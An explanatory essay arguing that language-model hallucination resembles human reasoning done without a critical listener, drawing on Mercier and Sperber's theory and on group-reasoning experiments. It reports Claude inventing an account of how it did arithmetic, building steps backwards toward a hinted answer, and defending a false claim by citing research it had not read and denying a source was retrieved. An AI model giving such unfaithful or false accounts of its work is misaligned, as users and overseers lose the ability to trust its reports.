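# AI hallucination as social reasoning without a group: the argument and the evidence

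## What AI hallucination is and what the social account claims

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are language models trained further to answer questions. Some of their statements are false or unsupported, yet read as fluently and confidently as the true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations. According to the statistical account, the most developed explanation, models hallucinate because of how they learn a distribution of text and because tests reward guessing.

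The social account starts from the theory, held by some cognitive scientists, that human reasoning evolved for making claims to others and judging theirs, so a person reasoning alone makes mistakes that a group would correct. If language models have learned from human writing to make claims as a speaker does, a hallucination may be a claim that no listener has corrected.

### How a language model produces an answer

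A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes how probable each possible next token is. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers usually add some randomness, so the program doesn't always pick the most probable token and the same question can get different answers. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking a model about the first person on the Moon. The model outputs "Neil Armstrong" because those words most commonly come next in the text it learned from, without consulting any record of the landing.

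The model learns these probabilities during pretraining. It begins with random internal settings, called weights, and predicts the next token in a piece of real text. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have made the actual token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Only some of what comes next is regular enough to learn. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* illustrates this with a sentence about going out with "my friend Mr." followed by a blank. The missing word is clearly a surname, but the sentence doesn't show which one, so "Smith" is about the best guess.

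Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, on comparisons in which people or other models pick the better answer, or on rewards for correct results. They use the last method to train reasoning models, which write a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Post-training also makes it possible for the model to abstain by replying that it does not know.

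*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, examines part of that process in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes an internal circuit that is active by default and makes the model say it lacks the information to answer. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppresses the circuit. The model did not know the name Michael Batkin, so the circuit stayed active and the model declined to answer a question about him. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

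### What counts as a hallucination

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or said it didn't know.

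A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. A misspelling is an error but not a hallucination, and the same is true of a wrong guess that the model marks as a guess. If a model makes up a date that happens to be right, the statement is still a hallucination because it is unsupported.

The term covers two faults that need different checks. A model may make a false statement about the world, as with PGGB, or it may depart from material the user supplied, for example by adding a clause to the summary of a contract that the contract lacks. Either fault can occur without the other, since a summary may faithfully repeat a document's mistakes or add something true that the document doesn't say. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the customary labels, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the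 prompt and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or external reality. Its intrinsic example is a request to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Anyone who has the prompt can catch an intrinsic error, but catching an extrinsic one requires knowledge from elsewhere. The social account mostly concerns extrinsic errors.

"Hallucination" is an awkward name, since nobody thinks the model perceives anything. Some writers prefer "confabulation", which in psychology means a sincere but false account that fills a gap in memory or invents a reason for one's own behaviour. In machine learning, "confabulation" can have a narrower sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reserves it for answers given without adequate knowledge, which tend to be arbitrary and to change from one attempt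 to the next. The psychological sense is the relevant one for comparing models with people.

### Three cases

In May 2025 Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. This is hallucination in its simplest form, because the model gave a specific false answer without any argument for it.

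A model can answer correctly but invent its explanation of how it got the answer. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the sum 36 + 59 and traced the computation. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic.

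The third case is a wrong first answer followed by made-up support. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, including the model's own, so an early mistake becomes part of the text that the rest must fit. Hargadon (2026), in *Hallucinating a Self*, reports an example from his own use of Claude, which affirmed the popular claim that writing one email with AI uses up a bottle of water. When he objected, Claude defended the claim and told him to read the original research, which it had not read. He then had a checking procedure retrieve the paper, where the half-litre figure applied to a batch of twenty to fifty exchanges. Claude replied that the procedure had never retrieved the source, and conceded only later. This is one user's anecdote, but Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern inside Claude. When given a hard problem and a hint about its answer, the model sometimes worked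 backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted figure.

### The argument in five premises

The social account runs as follows.

1. Human reasoning is for exchanging reasons: for justifying one's own claims to other people and evaluating theirs.
2. People therefore produce reasons lazily and judge other people's reasons strictly, and accuracy comes from the exchange.
3. Language models learn the speaker's part of this exchange from human text and human approval.
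4. People then use the models alone, with nobody answering back.
5. Much hallucination is therefore to be expected, and restoring the critic should reduce it.

The first two premises come from the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, who present their argumentative theory in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). Selective laziness, the tendency to be easy on one's own reasons and hard on other people's, is not a defect if listeners do their share of the checking. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) argues that one-sided reasoning does no epistemic harm as long as it meets epistemic vigilance, the checks by which listeners decide whom and what to believe. Without vigilant listeners, the one-sided reasoning goes unchecked.

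Premise 3 extends the argument from people to machines, and it is the easiest premise to doubt. Human text is full of claims and justifications, but it also contains objections, in book reviews, cross-examinations, corrections and quarrels. A model trained on all of it can therefore learn the listener's role too. The argument needs a narrower premise, that a model answering a question takes the answerer's role and does not use what it has learned about objecting. The question-and-answer format makes this plausible, and post-training would too if the people who rate answers prefer confident ones. Both effects need to be tested by experiment.

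Premise 4 also needs qualifying, because a chatbot always has at least one listener. That listener often lacks the knowledge to object, as when someone asks for a stranger's birthday. The 2025 paper on confirmation bias adds that models may suppress vigilance when users accept their output without scrutiny. "Alone" must therefore mean without a listener who can and does check the output. Even a determined listener may not be enough, since in the water-bottle exchange the model first responded to an objection with more unsupported claims.

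The argument fits two of the three cases better than the third. Made-up support for a wrong answer looks very much like what a lazy human arguer produces, and the carried 1 looks like a justification composed for an audience. The birthday is harder to explain because it involves no reasons, so a theory of reasoning has little direct bearing on it. A defender can say that a date is an intuitive claim, a conclusion put forward without attention to the reasons for it, and that in a group somebody would ask where it came from. That explains why the claim might survive when nobody asks, but not why the model produced a date at all.

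### Who has made the connection

No published work appears to set out all five premises. The numbered argument is a reconstruction from authors who each supply part of it.

*Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, comes closest to a full statement of the social account. It links lazy production and vigilant evaluation to multi-agent debate, in which several models answer, criticise one another and revise, and it proposes using such debates to measure how prone a model is to hallucinate. But it attributes hallucination to a model's lack of awareness of the limits of its knowledge, which is not a social cause. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies the argumentative theory differently, proposing that reasoning models do better because their traces simulate a conversation between differing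 perspectives. If so, a model can learn some of the listener's part, and premise 3 holds less well for reasoning models than for earlier plain chatbots.

An earlier paper, *Let's Argue Both Sides* (2024), comes close to premise 3. It hypothesizes that pretraining on human communication gives models a capacity for fast argumentative thinking. However, it treats this capacity as an asset and aims to improve the models' reasoning.

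Informal writers have come closer to the conclusion, mostly without drawing on the psychology. Hargadon holds that human text records what people do as well as what they claim, including their habit of defending themselves first and the facts second, and that the remedy is adversarial checking from outside. In an earlier essay, *LLMs as Separated Minds* (2026), he argues that language evolved more for coordination and social navigation than for accuracy. He also gives hallucination a second cause, which is that a model, unlike a human storyteller, has no direct contact with the world. A forum post from the early ChatGPT period, *LLMs and hallucination like white on rice*, makes the related point that people work hard to keep language aligned with the world, often through the practices of particular disciplines. The Astral Codex Ten essay points to shame. A pupil who knows nothing about the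 cotton gin could invent an essay on it for a tiny chance of marks, but fear of looking foolish prevents this. Training gives a model no such deterrent. Jablokov (2025), in *Nothing is more persuasive than the illusion of reasoning*, does draw on *The Enigma of Reason*, but to ask why readers find a model's explanations convincing.

### Three strengths of the claim

People can read the social account as a causal explanation, a functional analogy or a guide to design, and a finding that refutes one of these may not refute the others.

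The boldest claim is the causal explanation, that models hallucinate because training passed on the habits of human speakers. It would count heavily against this explanation if a model trained on argument and conversation invented obscure facts no more often than one trained on dry, accurate records. A mathematical result by Kalai and his co-authors already points the same way. They show that a pretrained model which fits its training text well will make errors about facts that have no learnable pattern, even if the text is free of error and contains admissions of ignorance. The proof doesn't depend on persuasion or listeners, so the invented birthday needs no social cause. Social learning could still add further hallucinations, or shape how a model explains and defends them.

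Floridi's group raises a more basic objection, that models generate candidate explanations without validating them and do no abductive reasoning, the kind that infers a likely cause from its effects. If they are right, a model can have inherited only the appearance of a human style of reasoning. Experiments on reasoning traces offer some support. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers interviewed for the article accept that such findings, especially those from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems. The objection also applies to people, because on the argumentative theory they often reach a conclusion first and find reasons for it afterwards.

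A defender can give up the causal story and keep the analogy between how models and people function. Whatever causes its errors, a lone model may, like a lone person, be undemanding towards its own claims, stricter with those of others, and more accurate after an exchange. This analogy would be weakened if models judged other models' claims no better than their own, or if groups of models behaved unlike groups of people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) offers some evidence of the second kind. It compares human groups with simulated ones on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards one must turn over to test a rule. The simulated groups reached identical final answers more often than the human groups did. Hiding the other members' messages made agreement collapse in the model's chat mode but barely reduced it in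 its reasoning mode, so much of the agreement in reasoning mode did not come from discussion. On a subjective task with no correct answer, the simulated groups agreed too little. The study measured agreement and not accuracy, so it is evidence against a close likeness between the two kinds of group, but it does not show that exchange fails to help models.

The account's only practical recommendation for design is to put a critic back. If this worked, it would not show that the psychology was right, since a second reader catches mistakes whatever their cause. The advice would fail if critics left the rate of false claims unchanged, or if they did no better than a simpler method using the same amount of computation, such as asking one model several times and comparing the answers. According to *ARGORA* (2026), which presents a system for structured argument between models, discussion can reduce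 the hallucinations that persist because nobody opposes them, but cannot eliminate misconceptions that all the participants share. Its results also suggest that below some threshold of competence, splitting a problem among several model "experts" can add noise and make the answers worse.

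## The theory that human reasoning evolved for exchanging reasons

The theory behind the first two premises starts from two puzzles about reason, described in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019). Only humans have reason, though almost any animal would benefit from a general tool for finding the truth and choosing well. Reason is also as prone to error as the rest of human thinking, though it should work well if it evolved to be such a tool. Mercier and Sperber argue that reason evolved for a narrower purpose, because humans depend far more than other animals on what others tell them and on working with others, and that it often does badly at anything else.

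### Why listeners need to filter what they hear

The argument begins with a point the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague made about animal signals in the 1970s, that communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. Senders who gained nothing would evolve to stop sending, and receivers who lost by listening would evolve to ignore the signals. Some signals are reliable because an animal can't fake them. In an interview, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier describes gazelles that jump on the spot in front of wild dogs. A sick or lame gazelle can't do this, so the jump is good evidence that the gazelle would outrun the dogs.

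Human speech mostly lacks such a guarantee. Mercier and Sperber point out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that anyone who says "I am not mute" proves it by speaking, but few other sentences work like that. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that honest mistakes are the smaller danger, because other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't. Diverging interests are the larger danger, because listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers do best to say whatever will have the desired effect, true or false. Listening could stay worthwhile only if listeners could tell which messages to believe, and epistemic vigilance is what lets them do this.

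People can be vigilant and still trust each other a great deal. Sperber's group compares this to walking down a crowded street. People walk close to strangers without worrying about collisions, but only because everyone watches others' paths a little and pays more attention when somebody behaves oddly. Mercier also rejects the idea that gullible ancestors slowly grew suspicious. He says chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something, since chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another. If the ancestors we share with them were similar, better checking allowed humans to accept more information than before.

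The psychologist Daniel Gilbert holds instead that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards. His team showed participants statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants distracted during the FALSE signal tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to spend effort doubting these statements, because they could conclude nothing further from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and participants no longer believed them automatically. Vigilance apparently takes effort, and people save it for claims that matter to them.

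### From trusting speakers to judging reasons

Listeners can check the speaker or the message. They adjust their trust to how competent and well-meaning a speaker seems, which children begin to do at about age three. They also notice when a message clashes with their beliefs, and may then reject it, or revise those beliefs if they trust the speaker enough.

However, a listener who believes only trusted speakers will reject many true and useful claims from everyone else, and an honest speaker without authority will often fail to get a true claim accepted.

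A speaker can persuade a listener who doesn't trust them by giving reasons. Suppose a stranger tells a walker that the ford ahead is too deep to cross. The walker crossed it easily last week and has no grounds for trusting the stranger. The stranger adds that it rained all night in the hills and that the stream beside them is already brown. The walker heard the rain and can see the stream, so she can judge for herself that these facts fit badly with a shallow ford. According to Mercier and Sperber, all argument works this way. The speaker offers premises that the listener already believes or will accept, and shows that accepting them but rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting both.

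The listener can therefore judge the claim by its content. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) write that a mathematical proof should convince a competent audience equally well whether it comes from a scoundrel or an honest person. They mention an experiment in which distrust of the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated equally strong arguments.

Speakers benefit from displaying coherence once listeners check for it, and when speakers argue, it becomes useful for listeners to get better at telling good arguments from bad. The abilities to produce and evaluate reasons therefore evolve together. Some critics took the 2011 paper to mean that reasoning is only for persuading people. Mercier and Sperber answer that the theory would make no evolutionary sense if audiences couldn't judge what they heard.

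Jean-Louis Dessalles, in a commentary printed with that paper, objects that the theory leaves out the speaker's motive. Better shared knowledge may be good for a group, but natural selection favours traits that benefit the individuals who have them. He suggests that people argue to advertise their skill at detecting lies and errors, which earns them status. Mercier and Sperber reply that their theory needs no benefit to the group, because speakers argue for claims they gain from having others believe. They add that people usually offer the first passable reason that comes to mind and try another if it fails, which takes little effort as a way to persuade but is a poor way to impress. This is a good reply for everyday conversation, though academic debate may be closer to what Dessalles has in mind.

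### Persuading others and justifying oneself

In 2011, the theory held that reasoning had one main function, argument. *The Enigma of Reason* added a second, justification. Mercier and Sperber now call their theory interactionist because "argumentative" describes only the first function.

The theory explains justification in much the same way as argument, but in terms of cooperation rather than communication. People cooperate with many others who are not relatives, and they need to know who is competent and fair. Behaviour is the most direct evidence, but it is open to interpretation. Someone who fails to turn up for a shared task may be lazy or have a sick child. People also learn about one another through gossip, and those with a bad reputation lose future partners. Everyone therefore has an incentive to explain their own conduct and to question the explanations others give.

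People use arguments to support a claim and justifications to support their own standing, but the same words can do both. For example, a participant who tells an experimenter why she chose an answer could use the same reason to convince another participant. Mercier and Sperber think such reasons generally play no part in producing the answer. They also distinguish justifications from other explanations. "I'm too tired to think" may explain a wrong answer, but it is not a reason in its favour.

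The philosopher Andy Norman has proposed a similar theory, in which reasoning evolved mainly to align people's intentions so that they could act together. Much ordinary reasoning fits his theory at least as well. Two people arguing over whether to walk or take the bus, for example, care more about agreeing on a plan than about having true beliefs. In another commentary on the 2011 paper, Pietraszewski made the related point that arguments can change what people expect to gain from a plan and also show whose side the speaker is on. Mercier and Sperber count the first use as ordinary reasoning, since one person still gives reasons for a conclusion and another judges them. They don't regard showing allegiance as a function of reason, because people can do that equally well by stating an opinion or wearing a badge.

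One of Mercier and Sperber's favourite examples could also support Norman's view. Twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain agreed completely about the final goal but disagreed about how to reach it. Through discussion they settled on ending the slave trade, which was achievable, before trying to free all slaves at once. Their intentions converged, but they converged on a sensible plan because the members could recognise the better reasons. Norman's disagreement with Mercier and Sperber is thus largely about which benefit drove the evolution of reasoning. Premise 1 is consistent with either view, since both treat reasoning as a way of dealing with other people.

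### Reasoning as a kind of intuition

Mercier and Sperber give "inference" and "intuition" special meanings. An inference is any process that draws new information from what a mind already has. Most inferences never reach awareness, such as those that tell us how far away an object is. An intuition is an inference whose result reaches awareness with a feeling of confidence, while the steps behind it stay hidden. Their example is seeing a dish on another table in a restaurant and feeling sure that one would love it, without knowing why.

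On this theory, reasoning also works by intuition, in this case the intuition that one thing is a good reason for believing or doing another. Most people see at once that the first half of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" supports the second, yet philosophers still dispute why it does. A long argument is a series of such steps, each of which has to seem sound to the reasoner. People are aware of their reasons and their conclusion, but not of the process that makes the reasons seem to support the conclusion.

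This departs from dual-process theories, which divide the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2 that corrects its mistakes. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, illustrates the contrast with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind immediately, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. In dual-process theories, System 2 exists to catch that error. Mercier and Sperber reply that people who reason about an intuition tend to look for support for it. Someone who thinks of ten cents and reasons alone will probably find that answer easy to defend. But if a companion adds up the two prices aloud, the same person can immediately recognize that the objection is sound.

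Some reviewers of the book accepted this part but questioned its account of how reasoning works. Chater and Oaksford (2018), in *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, agree that reasoning is better seen as a type of intuition than as a separate system, but ask in what sense it is a module, a specialised mental mechanism with its own task. Dutilh Novaes (2018), in *The enduring enigma of reason*, also disputes that it is a module. One difficulty with calling it a module is that people give reasons about everything from recipes to theology, which doesn't look like a specialised task.

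Sperber and Mercier (2018), in *Why a modular approach to reason?*, reply that the module has a single subject, reasons. Reasons can be about anything, so a narrow ability has a very wide reach. This deals with the difficulty about recipes and theology. They add that the usual objections apply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's peculiar version of modularity, but not to other versions that psychologists and biologists have found useful. Much of the remaining dispute is about how strictly to use the word "module", and little in the social account depends on that. The predictions about bias and laziness follow from what people use reasons for, so they would be the same if reasoning were a set of overlapping skills.

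### What the theory predicts

People gain nothing by giving arguments for the other side when they want to persuade someone, or by explaining why their own decision was stupid when they want to look reasonable. People who produce reasons should therefore show myside bias. The same people should be good at finding fault with claims they reject, because the theory predicts a bias toward their own side, not toward confirmation in general. Mercier and Sperber also distinguish this bias from simply relying on a belief. Someone who looks for their keys in the trousers where they remember leaving them, and not in their jacket, isn't arguing for anything.

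Myside bias determines which side a person's reasons support, while laziness concerns how good a reason must be to satisfy that person. Strong reasons take effort to find, and a speaker often can't tell beforehand what a listener will object to. It is easier to give the first plausible reason and learn from the reply what is missing. If the listener doesn't object, looking for a better reason would have been wasted effort. Children learn from such replies that "because I want it" is a bad argument for taking something from a sibling. The theory therefore predicts weak opening arguments that improve when somebody challenges them.

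Listeners, by contrast, lose both by accepting bad reasons and by rejecting good ones. They should therefore be demanding, but willing to change their minds when a strong argument contradicts their view or comes from someone they don't quite trust. This strictness, combined with lazy production, is the selective laziness of premise 2.

The claim about listeners is the most open to doubt. In a classic experiment by Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found more fault with a study that contradicted their opinion, which looks like biased evaluation. Mercier and Sperber say that these participants already had a position to defend and were producing counterarguments. That is plausible, but if every biased judgement can count as producing counterarguments, no result could show that evaluation is biased. The theory needs an independent way to tell when a listener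 is defending a position. Mercier and Sperber partly supply one, since they expect fair evaluation from people who have no stake in a particular answer and want the right one. In their later *Replies to Critics*, they accept that evidence of deep bias against challenging reasons would count against their view.

It is also unclear whether one-sidedness helps speakers persuade. Christopher Wolfe, another commentator on the 2011 paper, reports that readers rate essays more highly when they mention and rebut the opposing case. He also found that people wrote one-sided essays as often for a view they disagreed with as for their own. If myside bias makes arguments weaker, it seems an odd adaptation for persuasion, and Dutilh Novaes likewise disputes that it is an adaptation. The theory's best answer is that essays lack a listener, who in conversation would supply the opposing case for the speaker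 to rebut. This explains Wolfe's first finding better than his second, because people who argue for a view they reject are not protecting their own opinion. Explaining the second would require assuming that taking on the role of advocate is enough to bring out the bias.

### Why biased advocates can make a good group

Suppose four people each favour a different solution to a problem. Mercier and Sperber argue that it is much more efficient for each person to build the best case for one solution and let the others attack it than for each to examine all four impartially, which would mean doing much of the same work four times. Arguing this way also uses what each person knows, since people who favour a solution are often best placed to find the arguments for it. It saves work only if judging a case is easier than building one, which is usually true when people can see the force of an argument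 they would never have thought of.

Exchanging reasons works only if the members of a group disagree, since otherwise nobody will look for the flaws. They also need a common interest in getting the answer right, or they will defend their positions to the end, and good arguments must be able to change their minds. Under these conditions people in groups should do better than people alone, and experiments with logic problems generally find that they do. When everyone agrees from the start, each member adds reasons that nobody tests, and the group becomes more confident or more extreme. A person reasoning alone is in much the same situation, because they have to act as both advocate and judge.

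Chater and Oaksford ask how the rationality of an individual relates to the rationality that emerges between people. Part of the answer in Mercier and Sperber's theory is that a group's good judgement comes from its members, who are individually good at evaluating what others say. Discussion applies this ability to claims that the people making them would not have examined. The theory does not explain why an individual can't simply use the same ability on her own claims. Mercier and Sperber say that people can learn to do this to a limited degree, and that some scientists do it well, but that it goes against a natural inclination.

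Mercier and Sperber insist that reason evolved because it helps individuals persuade more people and be misled less often, and that any benefit to the group is a side effect. Dutilh Novaes questions whether it must be an adaptation of individuals rather than groups. The answer would change the theory's predictions very little, since a division of labour between biased advocates and strict listeners would be useful in either case.

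### Reasoning without company

People also reason alone, for instance when they plan a journey or wonder whether to change jobs. On the standard view, that was the original purpose of reasoning. *Why reason?* (Sterelny, 2018) describes this view as holding that individuals first became better at thinking and then, once they had language, began to reason together. Mercier and Sperber reverse the order, so that people first reasoned with other people and may have come to use reasoning privately later.

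The psychologist Jonathan Evans, commenting on the 2011 paper, thinks the private use of reasoning is now very important. He argues that even if reasoning evolved for argument, evolution could have adapted it to the new task of imagining future events and choosing between them. He points out that no government has used nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because leaders foresaw the consequences, and that forecasts now guide climate policy. Mercier and Sperber reply that people anticipate events through imagination and mental simulation, and that it isn't clear what reasoning in their sense adds. Their reply depends on a narrow definition of reasoning, because someone who lists the reasons for and against a route is reasoning by any definition. But Evans's examples don't support his view much either, because nuclear strategy and climate policy both come out of long arguments among many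 people.

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran suggest that private reasoning has the form of a conversation, which people have learned to hold with themselves, but that its function is to reach new conclusions. Mercier and Sperber take the conversational form as evidence for their own theory, since nobody designing a device for solitary thought would build it as a dialogue. This supports their account of where reasoning came from, but it is weaker evidence about what reasoning is for now, because a trait can keep the form of its first use while serving another.

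Keith Frankish suggests that people reasoning alone may gather arguments for a decision so that they won't abandon it later, in which case myside bias would help them stick to their plans. Mercier and Sperber answer that if weak resolve had been a serious problem, natural selection would more probably have strengthened resolve directly. They allow that solitary reasoning may have been useful enough to count as a function, but deny that it is the main one. Premise 1 should be read with that qualification.

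### Testing a claim about evolved function

In biology, a function of a trait is an effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. There is hardly any archaeological evidence of how early humans argued, and Mercier and Sperber know that their theory might look like a "just so story", a tale about origins that fits the facts but can't be checked. They ask which function fits the trait best. Human feet are good for both walking and running, but their flat stance suits walking better, which is strong evidence that walking is their main function. Similarly, a capacity for finding reasons for one side and judging other people's reasons fairly seems better suited to argument than to private inquiry.

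Mercier and Sperber write that several findings would undermine the inference. People might lack the traits in question, myside bias might affect all human thinking and so reveal nothing about reason in particular, discussion might fail more often than it succeeds, or another function might explain the traits better. These are real tests, but passing them would not rule out other evolutionary histories. In 2011 they conceded that most of their predictions also follow from other theories, but claimed that theirs has the advantage of explaining why the biases exist.

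The psychologist Cecilia Heyes finds it convincing that reasoning has a social function but less convincing that genetic evolution gave it one. *Cecilia Heyes on the social tuning of reason*, by Sperber, quotes this passage from her review. People might instead learn to reason from one another. Cathal O'Madagain raises a similar point about children, who pick up arguments, and objections to them, from parents and teachers. Mercier and Sperber reply that in many societies adults rarely justify their requests to children, yet children there can still tell some strong arguments from weak ones. They admit that the evidence from young children is open to question, because a child might treat a reason as just another piece of information rather than as support for the conclusion.

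If Heyes is right, the theory is wrong about the distant past, and how people reason might vary more with upbringing than Mercier and Sperber expect. But premise 2 requires only that people put little effort into their own arguments and judge other people's strictly. That habit would have the same effects whether they inherited it or learned it.

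## Experiments on people reasoning alone and in groups

Premise 2 is that people judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own, and that exchanging reasons makes a group more accurate than its members are alone. Psychologists have tested the second claim far more often than the first, usually with puzzles that have one right answer, so that they can count how many people and how many groups find it.

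### The Wason selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best known of these puzzles in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule holds for all four?

The right cards to turn are E and 7. An odd number on the back of the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel on the back of the 7, which is the card people overlook. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on its back could break the rule, because an even number can go with either a vowel or a consonant. The K doesn't need turning, since the rule concerns only vowels.

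Only about one person in ten gets this right alone. But people who have chosen the 4 can often see the mistake as soon as someone else asks what would follow if there were an A behind the 7. A fair test of premise 2 requires a problem like this, whose answer is hard to find but easy to recognise.

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 college students in a study published in 1998. Thirty-two students worked alone, and the rest discussed the problem in 20 groups of five or six. About 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups. Moshman and Geil attributed the difference to students reasoning together, not to imitation or pressure to conform.

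One member solving the puzzle and convincing the others can't easily explain so large a gap. If 9% of people can solve it, a random group of five has a 38% chance of including at least one solver, and a group of six has a 43% chance. Nearly half of the successful groups would then have started without anyone who knew the answer and must have worked it out together. However, the 9% represents only three of 32 people, so the true rate could be much higher. At 20%, between 67% and 74% of such groups would include a solver, and persuasion alone would nearly explain the result.

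*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) collects later studies, which found smaller but still large gains. In one American study, 9% were correct alone and 50% in groups. In Japan, Mercier and others found 20% and 63%. The Japanese result is useful because one might expect argument to work less well where people are more reluctant to contradict each other openly. Thomas Castelain and others have also reported benefits from argument in an indigenous Maya population.

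Cooperation doesn't seem to be essential for people to learn from a group. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion of the Wason task with auctions in which participants competed for money. People learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary group discussion. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and the feedback participants got from their winnings.

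In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues describe six studies in which participants estimated how well individuals and groups would do on the task. Most people underestimated how much discussion helps, and so did specialists.

### How persuasion differs from averaging

Groups can also beat individuals without exchanging reasons. In the classic example, retold by Delaware Public Media, the Victorian scientist Francis Galton analysed a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds, and the median guess was 9 pounds off. Some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel out.

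Voting would give very poor results on the Wason task, where answers are choices of cards and can't be averaged. If 9% of people know the answer, a majority of a random group of five will be right less than 1% of the time. Psychologists say "truth wins" when a group instead adopts the right answer even if only one member had it.

Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021), in *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, measured how voting affects a mistake that many people share. They gave reasoning problems to 95 people in Britain and the United States who never met. They then sampled these answers to form random groups of up to 25, a thousand times for each group size, and took the most common answer in each group. Some problems asked whether a conclusion followed logically when it was either valid but hard to believe or invalid but believable. Individuals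 averaged 1.45 right out of four on these, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones. Adding voters makes the most popular answer more likely to win, even when it is wrong, whereas an argument can change which answer is most popular. Most of the 35 people who had passed a short test of reflective thinking had the right answers, so voting helped in groups drawn from them.

Discussion in small groups can make a crowd's average estimate more accurate. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford describes an experiment at a live event where a crowd of 5,180 people made numerical estimates alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual ones. One might expect the opposite, because averaging and voting depend on diverse and independent opinions, and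 Mercier and Claidière (2021) explain in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that talking makes people's opinions less diverse and less independent.

Part of the reason may be that the groups worked through the questions together. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford describes later experiments in which groups did somewhat better when researchers told them to break a quantity into parts and estimate each part. Individuals using the same method alone did not get the same benefit. Exchanging reasons can therefore improve estimates too, though listeners can check much less in a rough estimate than they can with the Wason cards.

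### Arguments and confidence

A group might also reach the right answer because the member who has it sounds confident. That would count against premise 2, since listeners would be responding to confidence instead of judging reasons. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) ran four experiments to separate the two explanations, reported in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*.

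In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered three trick questions, including the bat-and-ball problem, and then read a short argument from an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. Students with the right answer who read an argument for the wrong one did not switch in any of 35 cases. The arguments were on paper and contained no expressions of certainty, so the writers' confidence could not have persuaded anyone.

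The second experiment used this problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

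Of 215 people who tried this online, only 19 both answered correctly and explained why, and none of them was persuaded by an argument for the wrong answer. Among the 166 who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds after reading the right argument, and nearly all of them could then justify the new answer. People who were more confident in their answer were no less likely to change it. Surprisingly, those who thought more highly of their own reason were more likely to give it up.

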